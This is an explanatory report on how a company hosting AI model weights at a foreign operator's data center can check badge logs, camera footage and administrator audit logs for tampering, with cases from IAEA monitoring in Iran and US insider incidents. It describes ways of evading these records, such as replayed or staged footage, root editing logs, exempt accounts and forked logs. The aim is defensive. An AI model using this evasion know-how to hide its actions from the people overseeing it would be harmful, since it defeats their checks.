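Door switches are more promising because they respond to the door, not the card. If a switch registers an opening that no badge event matches, someone needs to explain it. This works only if the badge administrator cannot suppress the switch's signal. Emersion Design (2026), a design firm, describes the intrusion sensors in the secure rooms of US intelligence agencies as a system separate from access control. But the US military's design criteria, *UFC 4-021-02* (2013), note that simple door switches can often feed into the access-control system. One administrator may then control both records, so the weight owner should ask which arrangement the host uses.

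It should also ask who receives the alarms. DoD prefers that a military base monitor its own alarms, which makes sense for an organization guarding its own property. A weight owner with machines in someone else's building needs the alarms to go to someone other than the building's operator. DoD's criteria also describe a central station, where a commercial firm receives and records the signals at its own premises. A firm hired by the California company could tell it about a door opening at 2:04 that was missing from the badge log, although the operator could still interfere with the switch or its wiring.

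An ordinary mirror of the event database copies deletions as well as new entries, so a second server protects against editing only if it keeps what the first one deletes and someone other than the badge administrator runs it. If the California company ran that server and received each event within seconds, the operator could no longer rewrite the night's records after the company started asking questions. It would have to prepare the false record in advance, for example by issuing the visitor's card under the technician's name the day before. The second server would then hold an exact copy of a misleading entry, and the company would need a picture of the doorway to discover who had used the card.

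## Camera footage

A picture of the hall doorway at 2:04 would show the California company who carried the technician's card and whether anyone followed them in. A camera facing the aisle would also show how long the person stood at the rack and perhaps what they did there, such as pushing a cable back into its socket or sliding the server out on its rails. The badge log contains none of this. Footage from a camera with a clear view of the right rack might settle the loose-cable question in a few minutes.

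### What the cameras miss

The host operator chooses where the cameras go, and most operators would start with the entrances, the loading dock and the ends of the aisles. From the end of an aisle, a technician's back hides their hands, and an open rack door can block the view of the technician entirely. Even from a better angle, replacing a fan in an open server looks much like attaching a device to its circuit board when the camera is three meters away, and no camera can show what is inside once the lid is back on.

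The company can ask for a still picture from every camera and mark on a floor plan the areas that no camera covers. It should keep the stills, because turning a camera by ten degrees can create a new blind spot, and the change is easy to notice when there is an old picture to compare.

Footage also disappears routinely, because recorders overwrite it after a set period to save space. A camera that records at 4 megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, so 500 such cameras fill roughly 650 terabytes in a month. If the company first becomes suspicious after the footage has been overwritten, it can't be recovered by asking for it. An operator with something to hide may therefore only need to delay answering requests until that happens. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the operator to preserve any footage as soon as the company asks.

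### Authenticating a video feed

Engineers who design cameras for nuclear inspections have worked on this problem for decades, because their cameras sit in plants that belong to the party under inspection. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, defines authentication by three conditions: the feed comes from the expected camera (authenticity), it comes at the expected time (freshness), and nobody has modified the images (integrity). The definition doesn't require the footage to be complete, so footage with an hour missing can still meet all three conditions.

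In an inspection camera, electronics close to the image sensor sign the image data before it leaves the housing. The housing is a tamper-indicating enclosure, so anyone who opens it leaves evidence. Because the signing happens inside the housing, a forger who wants a valid signature on a false picture has to get at the key without leaving a trace.

If the recorder signs the footage instead, the verifier has to protect the whole cable between the camera and the recorder. The operator owns that cable and any network switch on it, and someone who connects a different video source gets a valid signature on whatever they send. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a training overview from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the usual protection as metal conduit that an inspector checks by eye, and adds that inspectors need a better method. Checking conduit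 by eye would be difficult in a data hall with long cable runs above the ceiling.

Signing images at the sensor also helps the host. Richter explains in *Containment and Surveillance* that everything after the camera can be ordinary commercial equipment repaired by outside contractors, because altered images will fail the check. The Abu Dhabi operator could keep its own network and recorders and still hand over footage that it could not alter undetected. This holds only if someone else issues the cameras' keys, because an operator that manages them could install a valid key on a laptop and use it to sign false footage.

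### Replayed, generated and staged footage

The Abu Dhabi operator could send the company an hour of footage of an empty aisle from the night before. Baldwin and colleagues illustrate this kind of replay with the film *Ocean's Eleven*, in which casino guards watch a recording of a quiet vault while thieves are inside it. If the camera signs the time along with each image, the old footage will carry the old time and the company can detect the replay. The operator must not be able to set the camera's clock. A wall clock in the hall adds little, because the operator can set it to any time.

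AI-generated video gives a forger more freedom than replay because it can show things that never happened. An operator could use months of real footage of its own aisles to generate a clip of a technician reseating a cable at 2:10 and walking away. Reviewers can't count on spotting such a clip by eye, but if the camera signs its images, they can check for its signature. A generated file won't have a valid one.

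Neither protection works if the deception happens in front of the lens. A camera aimed at a photograph or a screen will sign an accurate image of it. One remedy is to have the cameras film each other, which makes it harder to put anything in front of one unobserved.

Baldwin and colleagues built a device that shines small spots of colored light into the scene in a pattern the operator can't predict. The pattern serves as a nonce, and the verifier looks for it in the pictures. In a laboratory mock-up with four colors of LED, a blue spot on a toolbox was visible to the naked eye in a brightly lit room, although software could work with a much fainter one. The team had not yet automated the detection. A forger would have to sense each flash and draw its reflection into the false picture before the camera took the next frame. That was difficult in 2014, but faster image generation has probably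 made it easier.

A staged scene defeats all of these measures. People act it out in front of a genuine camera, perhaps with a replica server in the rack like the dummies in the Supermicro case. The camera signs an accurate recording of the performance, and the spots of light fall on the actors as expected.

| What the company receives | Where the deception enters | Does a signature made beside the sensor expose it? |
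|---|---|---|
| Old footage fed into the cable or recorder | After the camera | Yes, if the camera also signs the time |
| Generated video fed into the cable or recorder | After the camera | Yes, because the forger lacks the camera's key |
| Old or generated video on a screen facing the lens | Before the camera | No |
| Staged scene | In the room | No |

To detect a staged scene, the company needs evidence that the camera is filming the actual server. For example, it could have the server flash a status light in a random pattern while the camera records. A determined operator could relay the pattern to a lamp on a replica, but would have to prepare for that test in advance.

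### Signed video in commercial cameras

Data centers buy their cameras from the general security market, where cameras that sign their footage were late to arrive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, reported in its 2011 handbook of inspection equipment that repeated searches had found no suitable off-the-shelf camera.

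The market has since moved in the agency's direction. Axis Communications, a Swedish manufacturer, sells cameras that sign video before it leaves the device. By 2025 ONVIF, the industry group whose standards let cameras and recorders from different makers work together, had a specification for signing media. A separate standard, C2PA, attaches a signed history to photographs and video, mainly for news and online media. Signing is voluntary, and it doesn't help a facility whose older cameras don't support it.

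The company should therefore ask which camera models the host uses, whether signing is turned on, who issues the certificates, and what housing the cameras have. A signing camera in an ordinary plastic dome protects footage from later edits by a guard, but the operator can still take the camera down and tamper with it undisturbed.

### How the agency's cameras work

Inspectors visit nuclear plants only at intervals. Between visits, the state and the operator control the buildings, so the IAEA monitors them with cameras. It had more than 1,400 by 2016, according to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016).

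The cameras have to cover the whole area of interest and take still pictures often enough to catch any moving item at least twice, so that inspectors can tell which way it went. If the fastest possible removal keeps the item in view for *T* seconds, a picture every *T*/2 seconds is enough. Fournier gives intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. The long intervals work in storage areas because moving the material there takes a crane. In a data center, however, pulling a drive out of a server might take only twenty seconds. One picture every ten minutes would have about a 3 percent chance of catching it, or no chance if the person knows when the camera takes its pictures.

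A sealed core inside the housing of the agency's current camera holds the image sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys. The camera signs each image, then encrypts it, and tampering with the housing destroys the keys, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012). The inspectorate acts as the certificate authority, so it, rather than the plant, decides which keys count as genuine.

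Each camera stores its images on an internal memory card, and devices in a sealed cabinet copy them. Both the camera and the cabinet have batteries in case the power fails. The agency also developed a battery-powered backup lamp, because pictures taken in the dark would be useless. An older camera model could store up to 150,000 still pictures on a 2-gigabyte card, enough for nearly three years at one every ten minutes but less than two days at one per second.

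Between visits, seals on the equipment make an entry hard to hide, though they don't keep anyone out. The most common type is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The agency records the random marks on the cap's inner surface beforehand, and inspectors later bring the seal back to headquarters to check that the marks match. Another type uses a bundle of optical fibers. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, and an inspector can photograph the pattern of light on the spot and compare it with the original.

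Inspectors collect the storage media on a visit, or the system transmits encrypted images to the agency's headquarters. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* gives an older count of about 420 remotely connected cameras out of 1,250. Some plant operators worry about live pictures leaving the site, and Richter describes a compromise in which the system releases images only after a preset delay but reports its own condition immediately. Once the agency has the images, software checks the signatures and picks out pictures with movement, and inspectors compare those with what the plant said it was doing.

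### Iran, from 2021

Iran's case shows that this design can't guarantee inspectors access to the footage. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA had installed extra cameras in Iran, including at workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped implementing it altogether on February 23, 2021. A temporary arrangement kept the cameras running, but the recordings stayed in Iran under IAEA seal (2022). Inspectors could service the equipment but not view the footage. Iran said it would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted sanctions within three months and would otherwise erase them, IranWire reported at the time. Iran neither handed over nor erased the recordings on that schedule, and the arrangement continued.

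In June 2021 an apparent act of sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran took down the agency's four cameras there. When inspectors saw them on September 4, one was in pieces, another was severely damaged and two looked intact. The wrecked camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing, according to an agency report that Bloomberg (2021) obtained. An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the storage device (Tasnim, *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site*). When asked whether the unit could have vanished that way, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said, "We have doubts about that" (quoted by Khera (2021), in *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*).

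Iran voiced suspicion that the attackers had used the agency's cameras. Israel Hayom reported that Grossi called the idea absurd and pointed out that the cameras could not transmit data once installed. This should reassure a host that fears spying, but it also meant that the only recordings were in Iran. The agency gave Iranian security officials a sample camera to analyze and installed replacements at Karaj in December 2021, but it could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

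In June 2022, Iran asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to remove all the equipment it had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors removed 27 cameras along with other instruments (IAEA, 2022). About 40 cameras stayed because a separate, older agreement covered them (World Nuclear News, *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*). At three of the sites, inspectors stored the removed cameras and their recordings there under IAEA seal (Murphy, 2022). In September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that even if Iran released the footage, the agency would still have to determine how complete and accurate it was (quoted in The Jewish Press, 2022).

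Inspectors call an unbroken account of where things are between checks "continuity of knowledge." The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that the agency had lost this continuity, and could not restore it, for Iran's centrifuges and their key parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. By then, Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 had hit buildings at Karaj, at the Tehran research center and at a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. Inspectors had left recordings and previously removed cameras in Tehran and Isfahan, and it is unclear whether any were still there.

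The strikes and Iran's suspension of cooperation also caused the agency to lose track of the enriched uranium itself. A year later it had regained access only to the Bushehr power plant and could give no current figure for Iran's centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan. Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

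None of this required anyone to break a signature or forge a picture. More than fifteen months of footage was unavailable because the recordings were in a country whose government would not release them. A commercial operator is unlikely to refuse so openly, so Karaj is the closer parallel for the Abu Dhabi site. At Karaj, a real attack provided an explanation for the missing memory unit that outsiders could doubt but not disprove. A fire or a failed disk in a data center would explain missing footage equally well.

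The California company would be safer if copies of the footage left the country every few minutes, since the operator could then withhold only footage not yet sent. The contract should also set a consequence for missing footage, whatever the cause, such as a halt to loading new models at the site until someone has inspected the machines. Footage may show the technician typing at a console for forty minutes, but the company will need another record to learn what they typed.

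## Administrator audit logs

An audit log can record what the technician typed, or at least what the server did in response. It is the most detailed of the four kinds of record, but also the easiest for the operator's staff to change, because the people whose actions it covers usually run the machine that stores it.

### How a server makes an entry

Most AI servers run the Linux operating system. Suppose the technician logs in at the console at 2:06 and opens the file of model weights. The program that opens it has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to the disk. The kernel checks the request against a list of audit rules. If a rule covers that file, the kernel generates an event with the time, the program, the file and the account that originally logged in. The recorded login account normally stays the same even if the technician switches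 to an administrator's account. A logging process writes the event to a file on the local disk. Many sites also forward events to a central collector, a separate server that stores the logs of the whole hall.

Linux's administrator account, root, has power over every stage that takes place on the server.

| Stage | Who can interfere | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel event | Root | Change the rules so that an account, program or file generates no events |
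| Logging process | Root | Stop it, or feed it invented events |
| Local file | Root | Edit or delete entries |
| Transfer to the collector | Root, and whoever runs the network | Stop, delay or filter the messages |
| Central collector | The collector's administrators | Drop, edit or delete entries from any server |

Stopping the logging process or changing its rules normally generates an event, and once the collector has that event, root on the server can't delete it. Linux can also lock the rules so that changing them requires a restart. But an administrator with enough skill can alter the running kernel unless the site has blocked this, and the collector would then store whatever the altered kernel produced.

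Log entries can also go missing without anyone tampering with them. A busy server can generate events faster than the logging process can write them, and the operator has to choose whether the kernel drops the excess or halts the machine. Few operators would stop a training run for this reason. The kernel counts the events it drops, so the California company should ask for that count along with the log.

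The audit log can help check the loose-cable story. A server that loses only its network cable keeps running, so its local log should contain forty minutes of routine entries, such as scheduled tasks. If the log stops at 2:10 and resumes with startup messages at 2:50, the server was off, and the operator needs to explain why a cable repair required that. With root access, the operator could fabricate the missing entries, but only if it noticed the gap before sending the file at noon.

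### Logs across the cluster

Several other systems in the hall keep logs, including the scheduler, which assigns jobs to servers. If the site works as a cloud, they also include the control plane, the system through which customers and administrators create machines, accounts and permissions.

| Log | What it records | Who can change it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Who submitted each job, which servers ran it and when | Scheduler administrators | Work by someone who logs in to a server directly |
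| Storage | Which account read or wrote which file, if the operator turns this on | Storage administrators | Copying straight from the disks or from backups |
| Control plane | Requests to create machines, copy disks or change permissions | The cloud provider, and in some respects the customer's top administrators | Most of what happens inside a running machine |

Theft of the weights is hard to detect from the storage log. Servers read the whole weights file each time the model starts, so a thief's read looks like any other. Operators also often leave read logging off because it produces so many entries.

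Comparing the storage log with the scheduler log helps more. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the storage log shows someone reading 2 terabytes in an hour when the scheduler started no job, somebody should explain the difference. A storage administrator without access to the scheduler would find it difficult to forge logs that agree. But the host operator employs the administrators of both systems, so it could have them alter both logs to match.

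### The computer below the operating system

Nearly every data center server contains a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller. It has its own processor and software, and usually its own network port, and it works even when the server is off. Administrators use it to remotely turn the server on or off, watch its screen, type as if at its keyboard, and start it from a disk image sent over the network.

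Linux can't audit the controller. If someone uses the controller to cut the power, the Linux log ends there. The controller has its own event log, which records power changes, hardware faults and, on servers with a switch to detect it, the opening of the case. This log holds a limited number of entries, and the controller's administrators can clear it, although doing so usually leaves an entry showing that it was cleared.

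A weight owner can negotiate to be the only party with root on its rented servers. That keeps the operator's staff out of Linux, but the operator will normally keep access to the management controller, which it needs for repairs. The weight owner should therefore also ask for the controller's log and require the controller to send each event to the collector as it happens.

### Actions that leave no entry

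If someone removes a disk and reads it in another machine, the original server doesn't log any access to the files. Linux may record that the disk disappeared, but a failed disk leaves much the same record. Encrypting the disk protects against this better than logging does, provided the operator can't get the key.

If someone starts the server from other media, such as a USB stick, the installed system and its audit rules don't run, so that person can read the server's unencrypted disks and edit the old log file. Afterward the log contains a gap followed by a normal startup. A probe on the wires between the processor and its memory causes no gap, because it can read data without sending the kernel any request.

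The last case requires no hardware, only an account that is exempt from the audit rules. Sites commonly exempt the backup account, for example, because it reads every file every night and would flood the log. Anyone who can log in as that account can read the weights without generating an event, so the log can be incomplete even though every entry in it is true. It is therefore worth requesting the audit rules, along with their change history and a reason for every exemption.

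### The Akhter brothers

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, were engineers at a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Prosecutors don't name the company, but *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, identified it as Opexus. Both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. When the company discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired them in an online meeting on February 18, 2025.

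The company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m. but left Muneeb's working. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Muneeb was on the network by 4:55. He locked other users out of a government database and deleted it, and at 4:58 he deleted a Department of Homeland Security database. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, many of them holding public-records requests or sensitive investigative files, and had also asked the AI tool how to clear all the event logs on a Windows server.

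At 5:14 Sohaib said, "They're gonna probably raid this place," and Muneeb replied that he would clean up. That evening Muneeb copied about 1,805 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission files from his company laptop to a USB drive. Three days later a co-conspirator wiped both brothers' laptops by reinstalling the operating system.

A jury convicted Sohaib on May 7, 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. He faced up to 21 years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for September 9. Muneeb had pleaded guilty on April 15 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026 but doesn't say which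 brother it is for.

The indictment says the brothers deleted event logs as well as databases, yet it gives the time of each step to the minute. It doesn't give the source of this evidence, but some of it must have been out of their reach. Sohaib couldn't edit the records of systems that had just denied him access, and the AI tool's provider may have kept the two questions. The security firm Mandiant began investigating on February 24, after the laptops had been wiped, and still found that Muneeb's account had copied the files to the USB drive. Either the laptop had already sent its records elsewhere, or Mandiant recovered traces that survived the system's reinstallation.

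Muneeb was also badly prepared, since he asked how to clear the logs only after he had started deleting databases. A host operator could plan a cover-up in advance and would own every system involved except the AI tool.

Like the California company, the agencies that used Opexus depended on their host to tell them what had happened. Opexus wrote to customers that there was "no evidence" that the brothers had taken sensitive customer information. One affected agency pointed out in its own analysis that Mandiant's finding about the USB drive contradicted this. Opexus may not have known about the files when it wrote. But even the outside investigator, Mandiant, was working for a law firm that had advised Opexus's owner on a merger, not for the customers.

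After he was fired, Sohaib emailed dozens of government employees, claiming that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password for the databases. He had an obvious grudge, but if the claim is true, an accurate audit log of those databases could show what someone did without showing who did it.

### An allegation at the US labor board

The Akhters tried to erase records that their employer wanted to keep. A disputed account from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles unfair labor practice complaints, describes an order not to make records at all.

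Daniel Berulis, who worked on the agency's cloud systems, made the allegation in a sworn declaration to Congress, part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Berulis says that on March 3, 2025, an assistant chief information officer relayed instructions to give DOGE staff accounts with the highest level of access and to keep "no logs or records" of the accounts created. Taken literally, the instruction covers records of the accounts' creation, not their activity. But he adds that accounts at that level can hide logs, send them elsewhere or, in some applications, remove them, and that only Microsoft, which ran the cloud, could have stopped a malicious user.

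Over the following days, Berulis reports, he found a network monitoring tool switched off and a large block of records missing. Network equipment still recorded a spike in outgoing traffic, and about 10 gigabytes appeared to have left the agency. The cloud bill rose 8 percent in a month, although no new resources were listed. Berulis could not tell which accounts were responsible.

The agency denies this. Its spokesman said that DOGE had not requested or received access to its systems, and that an internal investigation had found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025). Agency officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that DOGE first contacted them on April 15, six weeks after the visit Berulis describes. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board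 Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) found that two DOGE staff members received accounts that April and never signed in. GAO did not examine the period before April 16, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the agency's inspector general.

That investigation was still open in July 2026, according to a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026). Wired also cited a footnote in which GAO said the agency had deleted the two accounts before auditors asked to observe the systems. Wired concluded that GAO could no longer confirm what the agency's staff had told it. That conclusion seems too strong, since GAO did review the accounts' sign-in logs, and organizations routinely delete the accounts of people who have left.

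If Berulis is right, this was suppression by authority, because the staff who would normally have kept the records had orders not to. The dispute is hard to settle from the audit log, since one would expect it to be empty whether nobody visited or the visitors' accounts were exempt from logging. The most useful evidence in the declaration comes from the bill and the traffic counters, which exist for other purposes. The California company could likewise ask for the hall's network traffic totals for the night.

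### What the NIST controls assume

The standard US catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control called AU-9, which requires an organization to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion. One enhancement to the control limits the management of logging to a subset of administrators, because people whose actions are logged might interfere with the log. Others require storing the records on a physically separate system, protecting them cryptographically, writing them to write-once media, or having two people approve a deletion. NIST's baseline for high-impact systems includes the first three enhancements but leaves write-once media and dual approval optional.

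These measures are sensible and would have made Muneeb Akhter's cleanup harder. But the control forbids only "unauthorized" changes, and in a hosted facility the operator decides who has authorization, so an administrator who deletes entries on management's orders has permission. Management also chooses when to write entries to permanent media, and staff can still change them until then. *Tamper-evident logging for protecting cloud data* (Chan and Porter, 2017) proposes hardware that would expose even changes made by root, though someone outside the operator would still have to check the logs.

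A related control, AC-5, requires separation of duties, which means that no one person should hold all the powers needed to misuse a system and hide it. Someone who wants to copy the weights secretly must both read the file and delete the log entry. If one administrator controls the storage and another controls the log, the first needs the second's help. The second has good reason to refuse because the employer pays them to protect the log and would punish them for altering it, so the protection depends on the employer wanting them to refuse.

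If the employer itself wants the weights copied, the incentives reverse, and an administrator who refuses risks their job. The same reversal happens with two-person entry at a door. The California company can't tell from the organization chart whether the employer wants the weights copied.

### How many people a cover-up needs

Separation of duties can still help the outsider, because every extra person a dishonest operator has to involve might talk. Suppose that each person who knows about the deception has a 2 percent chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the others. If three people know, the chance that nobody tells in the first year is 0.98³, or about 94 percent. If twenty people know, the chance that nobody tells in five years is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

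So the reply works well against a long-running scheme but poorly against a theft that takes one night. Hiding one visit to one server might take only a technician, a log administrator and a manager. People who believe a cover story have nothing to leak, and a leak two years after the theft would not recover the stolen weights.

Berulis's case partly supports the reply. By his account, he was told to stay out of DOGE's way, but he noticed the missing records and went to Congress. He had lawyers and the protection of US whistleblower law, yet his lawyers say someone taped a threatening note to his door. An engineer in Abu Dhabi under a government order to keep quiet would take a much greater risk by reporting. The California company could slightly improve its chances of being told with a contract that lets the operator's staff report directly to it and bars retaliation.

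More than a year after Berulis came forward, his allegation remained unresolved. A witness can tell the company that someone altered the log for the night of the visit, but the operator can deny it and produce a file that looks normal. The company would be in a much stronger position if it already held a hash of the original to check that file against.

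## Tamper-evident logs

In a tamper-evident log, the server computes a new short hash each time it adds an entry, and each hash depends on all the entries so far. An outsider who keeps one of these hashes can later detect a change to any entry it covers.

### Hash chains

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which the server computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

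As a simple example, suppose each entry is only a time written as a number, so 2:04 becomes 204. The chain starts from zero, and H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. A real log would use a function like SHA-256, because anyone could work backward through this arithmetic.

| Entry | Event | Number | Original hash | Entry 3 deleted, old hashes kept | Entry 3 deleted, later hashes recomputed |
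|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card opens hall door | 204 | 204 | 204 | 204 |
| 2 | Technician logs in | 206 | 530 | 530 | 530 |
| 3 | Server case opens | 210 | 640 | – | – |
| 4 | Server restarts | 250 | 090 | 090 | 680 |
| 5 | Technician logs out | 255 | 045 | 045 | 335 |

If someone deletes entry 3 and leaves the rest unchanged, the check fails at the next entry. The verifier multiplies 530 by 31, adds 250 and keeps the last three digits of the result, which are 680, but the file contains 090.

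The host operator can easily get around this because it runs the server and computing H requires no secret. It can recompute the last two hashes, as shown in the right-hand column, so that the shortened log passes every check.

The rewritten log ends in 335, though, and the original ended in 045. If the California company received 045 at 2:55, it can tell that the file it got at noon is a different log. A hash like this, usually signed and sent with the number of entries, is called a checkpoint. It protects only the entries that came before it, so a checkpoint from 2:06, with the hash 530, would match both versions.

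The interval between checkpoints therefore matters. *CUSTOS* (2026) proposes an evidence log that sets a checkpoint every 1,000 records, and claims to detect only changes made after a checkpoint. A busy server might write 1,000 entries in a few seconds, but a badge system that records 500 entries a day would take two days. Setting checkpoints at fixed time intervals makes more sense for badge logs.

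It also matters who keeps the checkpoints. Amazon's CloudTrail logs activity in its cloud and supplies hashes that customers can use to check those logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that customers must then trust Amazon as the operator, which doesn't work if the operator is a party to a dispute.

### Keys that the server erases

Some machines can't send checkpoints often. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a log for a machine that contacts a trusted computer only occasionally and might be taken over by an intruder in between. The machine marks each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key in a way nobody can reverse.

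The machine and the trusted computer start out sharing a key, *A*(0). For each entry, the machine updates a hash chain and computes a tag:

*tag*(*i*) = MAC(*A*(*i*), *h*(*i*))

MAC stands for message authentication code. It works much like a signature, except that the same secret key both makes and checks the tag. The machine then computes the next key and erases the old one:

*A*(*i* + 1) = H(*A*(*i*))

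An intruder who takes over after entry 5,000 finds key 5,001 and can compute every later key from it, but none of the earlier ones, because nobody can run the hash function backward. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write replacements with valid tags. The trusted computer still has *A*(0), so it can work out all the keys and check the whole log.

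This would help against a bribed technician who logs in at 2:06 as an ordinary user and gains root access at 2:10. By then, the login entry already has its tag, and the key that made the tag is gone.

Journald, the logging program in almost every modern Linux system, includes a version of this, although administrators have to set up the keys. It seals the log at fixed intervals instead of after each entry. If the interval is fifteen minutes, someone who breaks in at 2:10 can still alter everything logged since 2:00 without detection, including the login at 2:06.

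Journald's sealing also had serious flaws from its introduction in 2012. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found that the verification tool didn't check whether an old entry had been sealed with a much later key. An intruder could therefore use the current key to forge entries with any past date, and the tool would accept them. A second flaw let an intruder cut off the end of the log, and a third hid chosen entries from filtered searches. Version 255 of systemd, which includes journald, fixed the first two. If the operator offers sealed Linux logs as evidence, the company should ask which version of systemd the servers run.

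### Cutting off the end

Hash chains and forward-secure tags generally don't reveal that the end of a log has been cut off. If an intruder deletes the last ten entries of a 5,000-entry log, the remaining 4,990 still form a valid chain with valid tags, so a verifier who doesn't know how many entries to expect will find nothing wrong. The most recent entries are the ones an intruder most wants to remove, because they record how the break-in happened.

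Schneier and Kelsey's design includes a closing entry, after which the machine erases the last key. A finished log without a closing entry is suspicious, and an intruder who arrives later can't add one at an earlier point. This check doesn't work on a log that is still running, because it has no closing entry yet.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, named this the truncation attack and proposed keeping a single combined tag for the whole log. Later systems use a simple form of the idea:

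*T*(*i*) = *T*(*i* − 1) ⊕ MAC(*K*(*i*), entry *i*)

Here *K*(*i*) is the key for entry *i*, and ⊕ is an operation on bits that cancels out when repeated with the same value. To remove entry 5, the intruder needs the combined tag for the first four entries, *T*(4). They could get it by combining *T*(5) with the tag of entry 5, but the machine has erased both that tag and the key that made it, so the shortened log won't match any combined tag the intruder can produce.

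A mismatch in a single combined tag shows that something in the log has changed but not which entry. *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (Hartung, 2017) describes attacks that break two of Ma's schemes for combining tags. Both schemes had published security proofs, but the proofs contained errors. A buyer should therefore prefer a scheme that other researchers have tried to break.

### Logs built as trees

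Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that a checkpoint covers a particular entry, the company needs data for every entry between the two. In a log of 80 million events, that could mean an 800-megabyte file, according to Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their design needs about 3 kilobytes for the same check.

It uses a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The server hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

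root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

The signed root is the checkpoint. To prove that it covers the third entry, the operator sends the entry with *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The company computes *c* from the entry, combines it with *d*, combines that result with H(*a*, *b*), and compares the final result with the root it already holds.

The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof.

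A second kind of proof shows that a new checkpoint extends an old one. Suppose the company holds the root of the first four entries, *R*(4), and the log has since grown to eight. The new root is

*R*(8) = H(*R*(4), *S*)

where *S* is the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The operator sends *S*, and the company checks that the two sides match. If the operator had changed entry 3 in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to *R*(4), and the operator couldn't find a value of *S* that made up for it. Other log sizes need a few more hashes. Once the proof succeeds, the company can discard the old checkpoint and keep only the new one.

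These short proofs also help with confidentiality. A host with several tenants has good reason not to give one of them the badge log for the whole hall. With a tree, it can hand over only the entries about that tenant's racks and prove that each one belongs to the log.

The operator can also prove that it has left out no entries flagged as relevant. In an extension that Crosby and Wallach describe, the server flags each relevant entry and every branch above it, and includes the flags in the hashes. The company can then check that every branch the operator withheld is unflagged. However, the operator could defeat this check by leaving the flag off a relevant entry when first writing it.

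The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere. Either rate is plenty for logging door entries and administrator logins, but too slow for logging every request a busy server makes to its kernel, which can be hundreds of thousands per second.

### Two versions of the same log

Each outsider can compare a new checkpoint only with the ones it has already seen. The Abu Dhabi operator could exploit this by keeping two logs from 2:10 onward, one that records the opened case and one that omits it. It could show the first to the US export control officer and the second to the company. Both logs would grow normally, and both outsiders' checks would succeed every night.

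To expose an operator that keeps two logs, the outsiders have to compare checkpoints over a channel the operator doesn't control. If the company and the chip vendor hold different roots for the first 5,000 entries, both signed by the operator, they have strong evidence that it kept two logs. Neither has to show the other any entries. Crosby and Wallach also suggest publishing checkpoints where everyone will see the same one, such as in a newspaper.

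If the company is the only outsider receiving checkpoints, it has no one to compare them with. Publishing them would still be worthwhile, because it would commit the operator to one version of the log that anyone investigating later could see.

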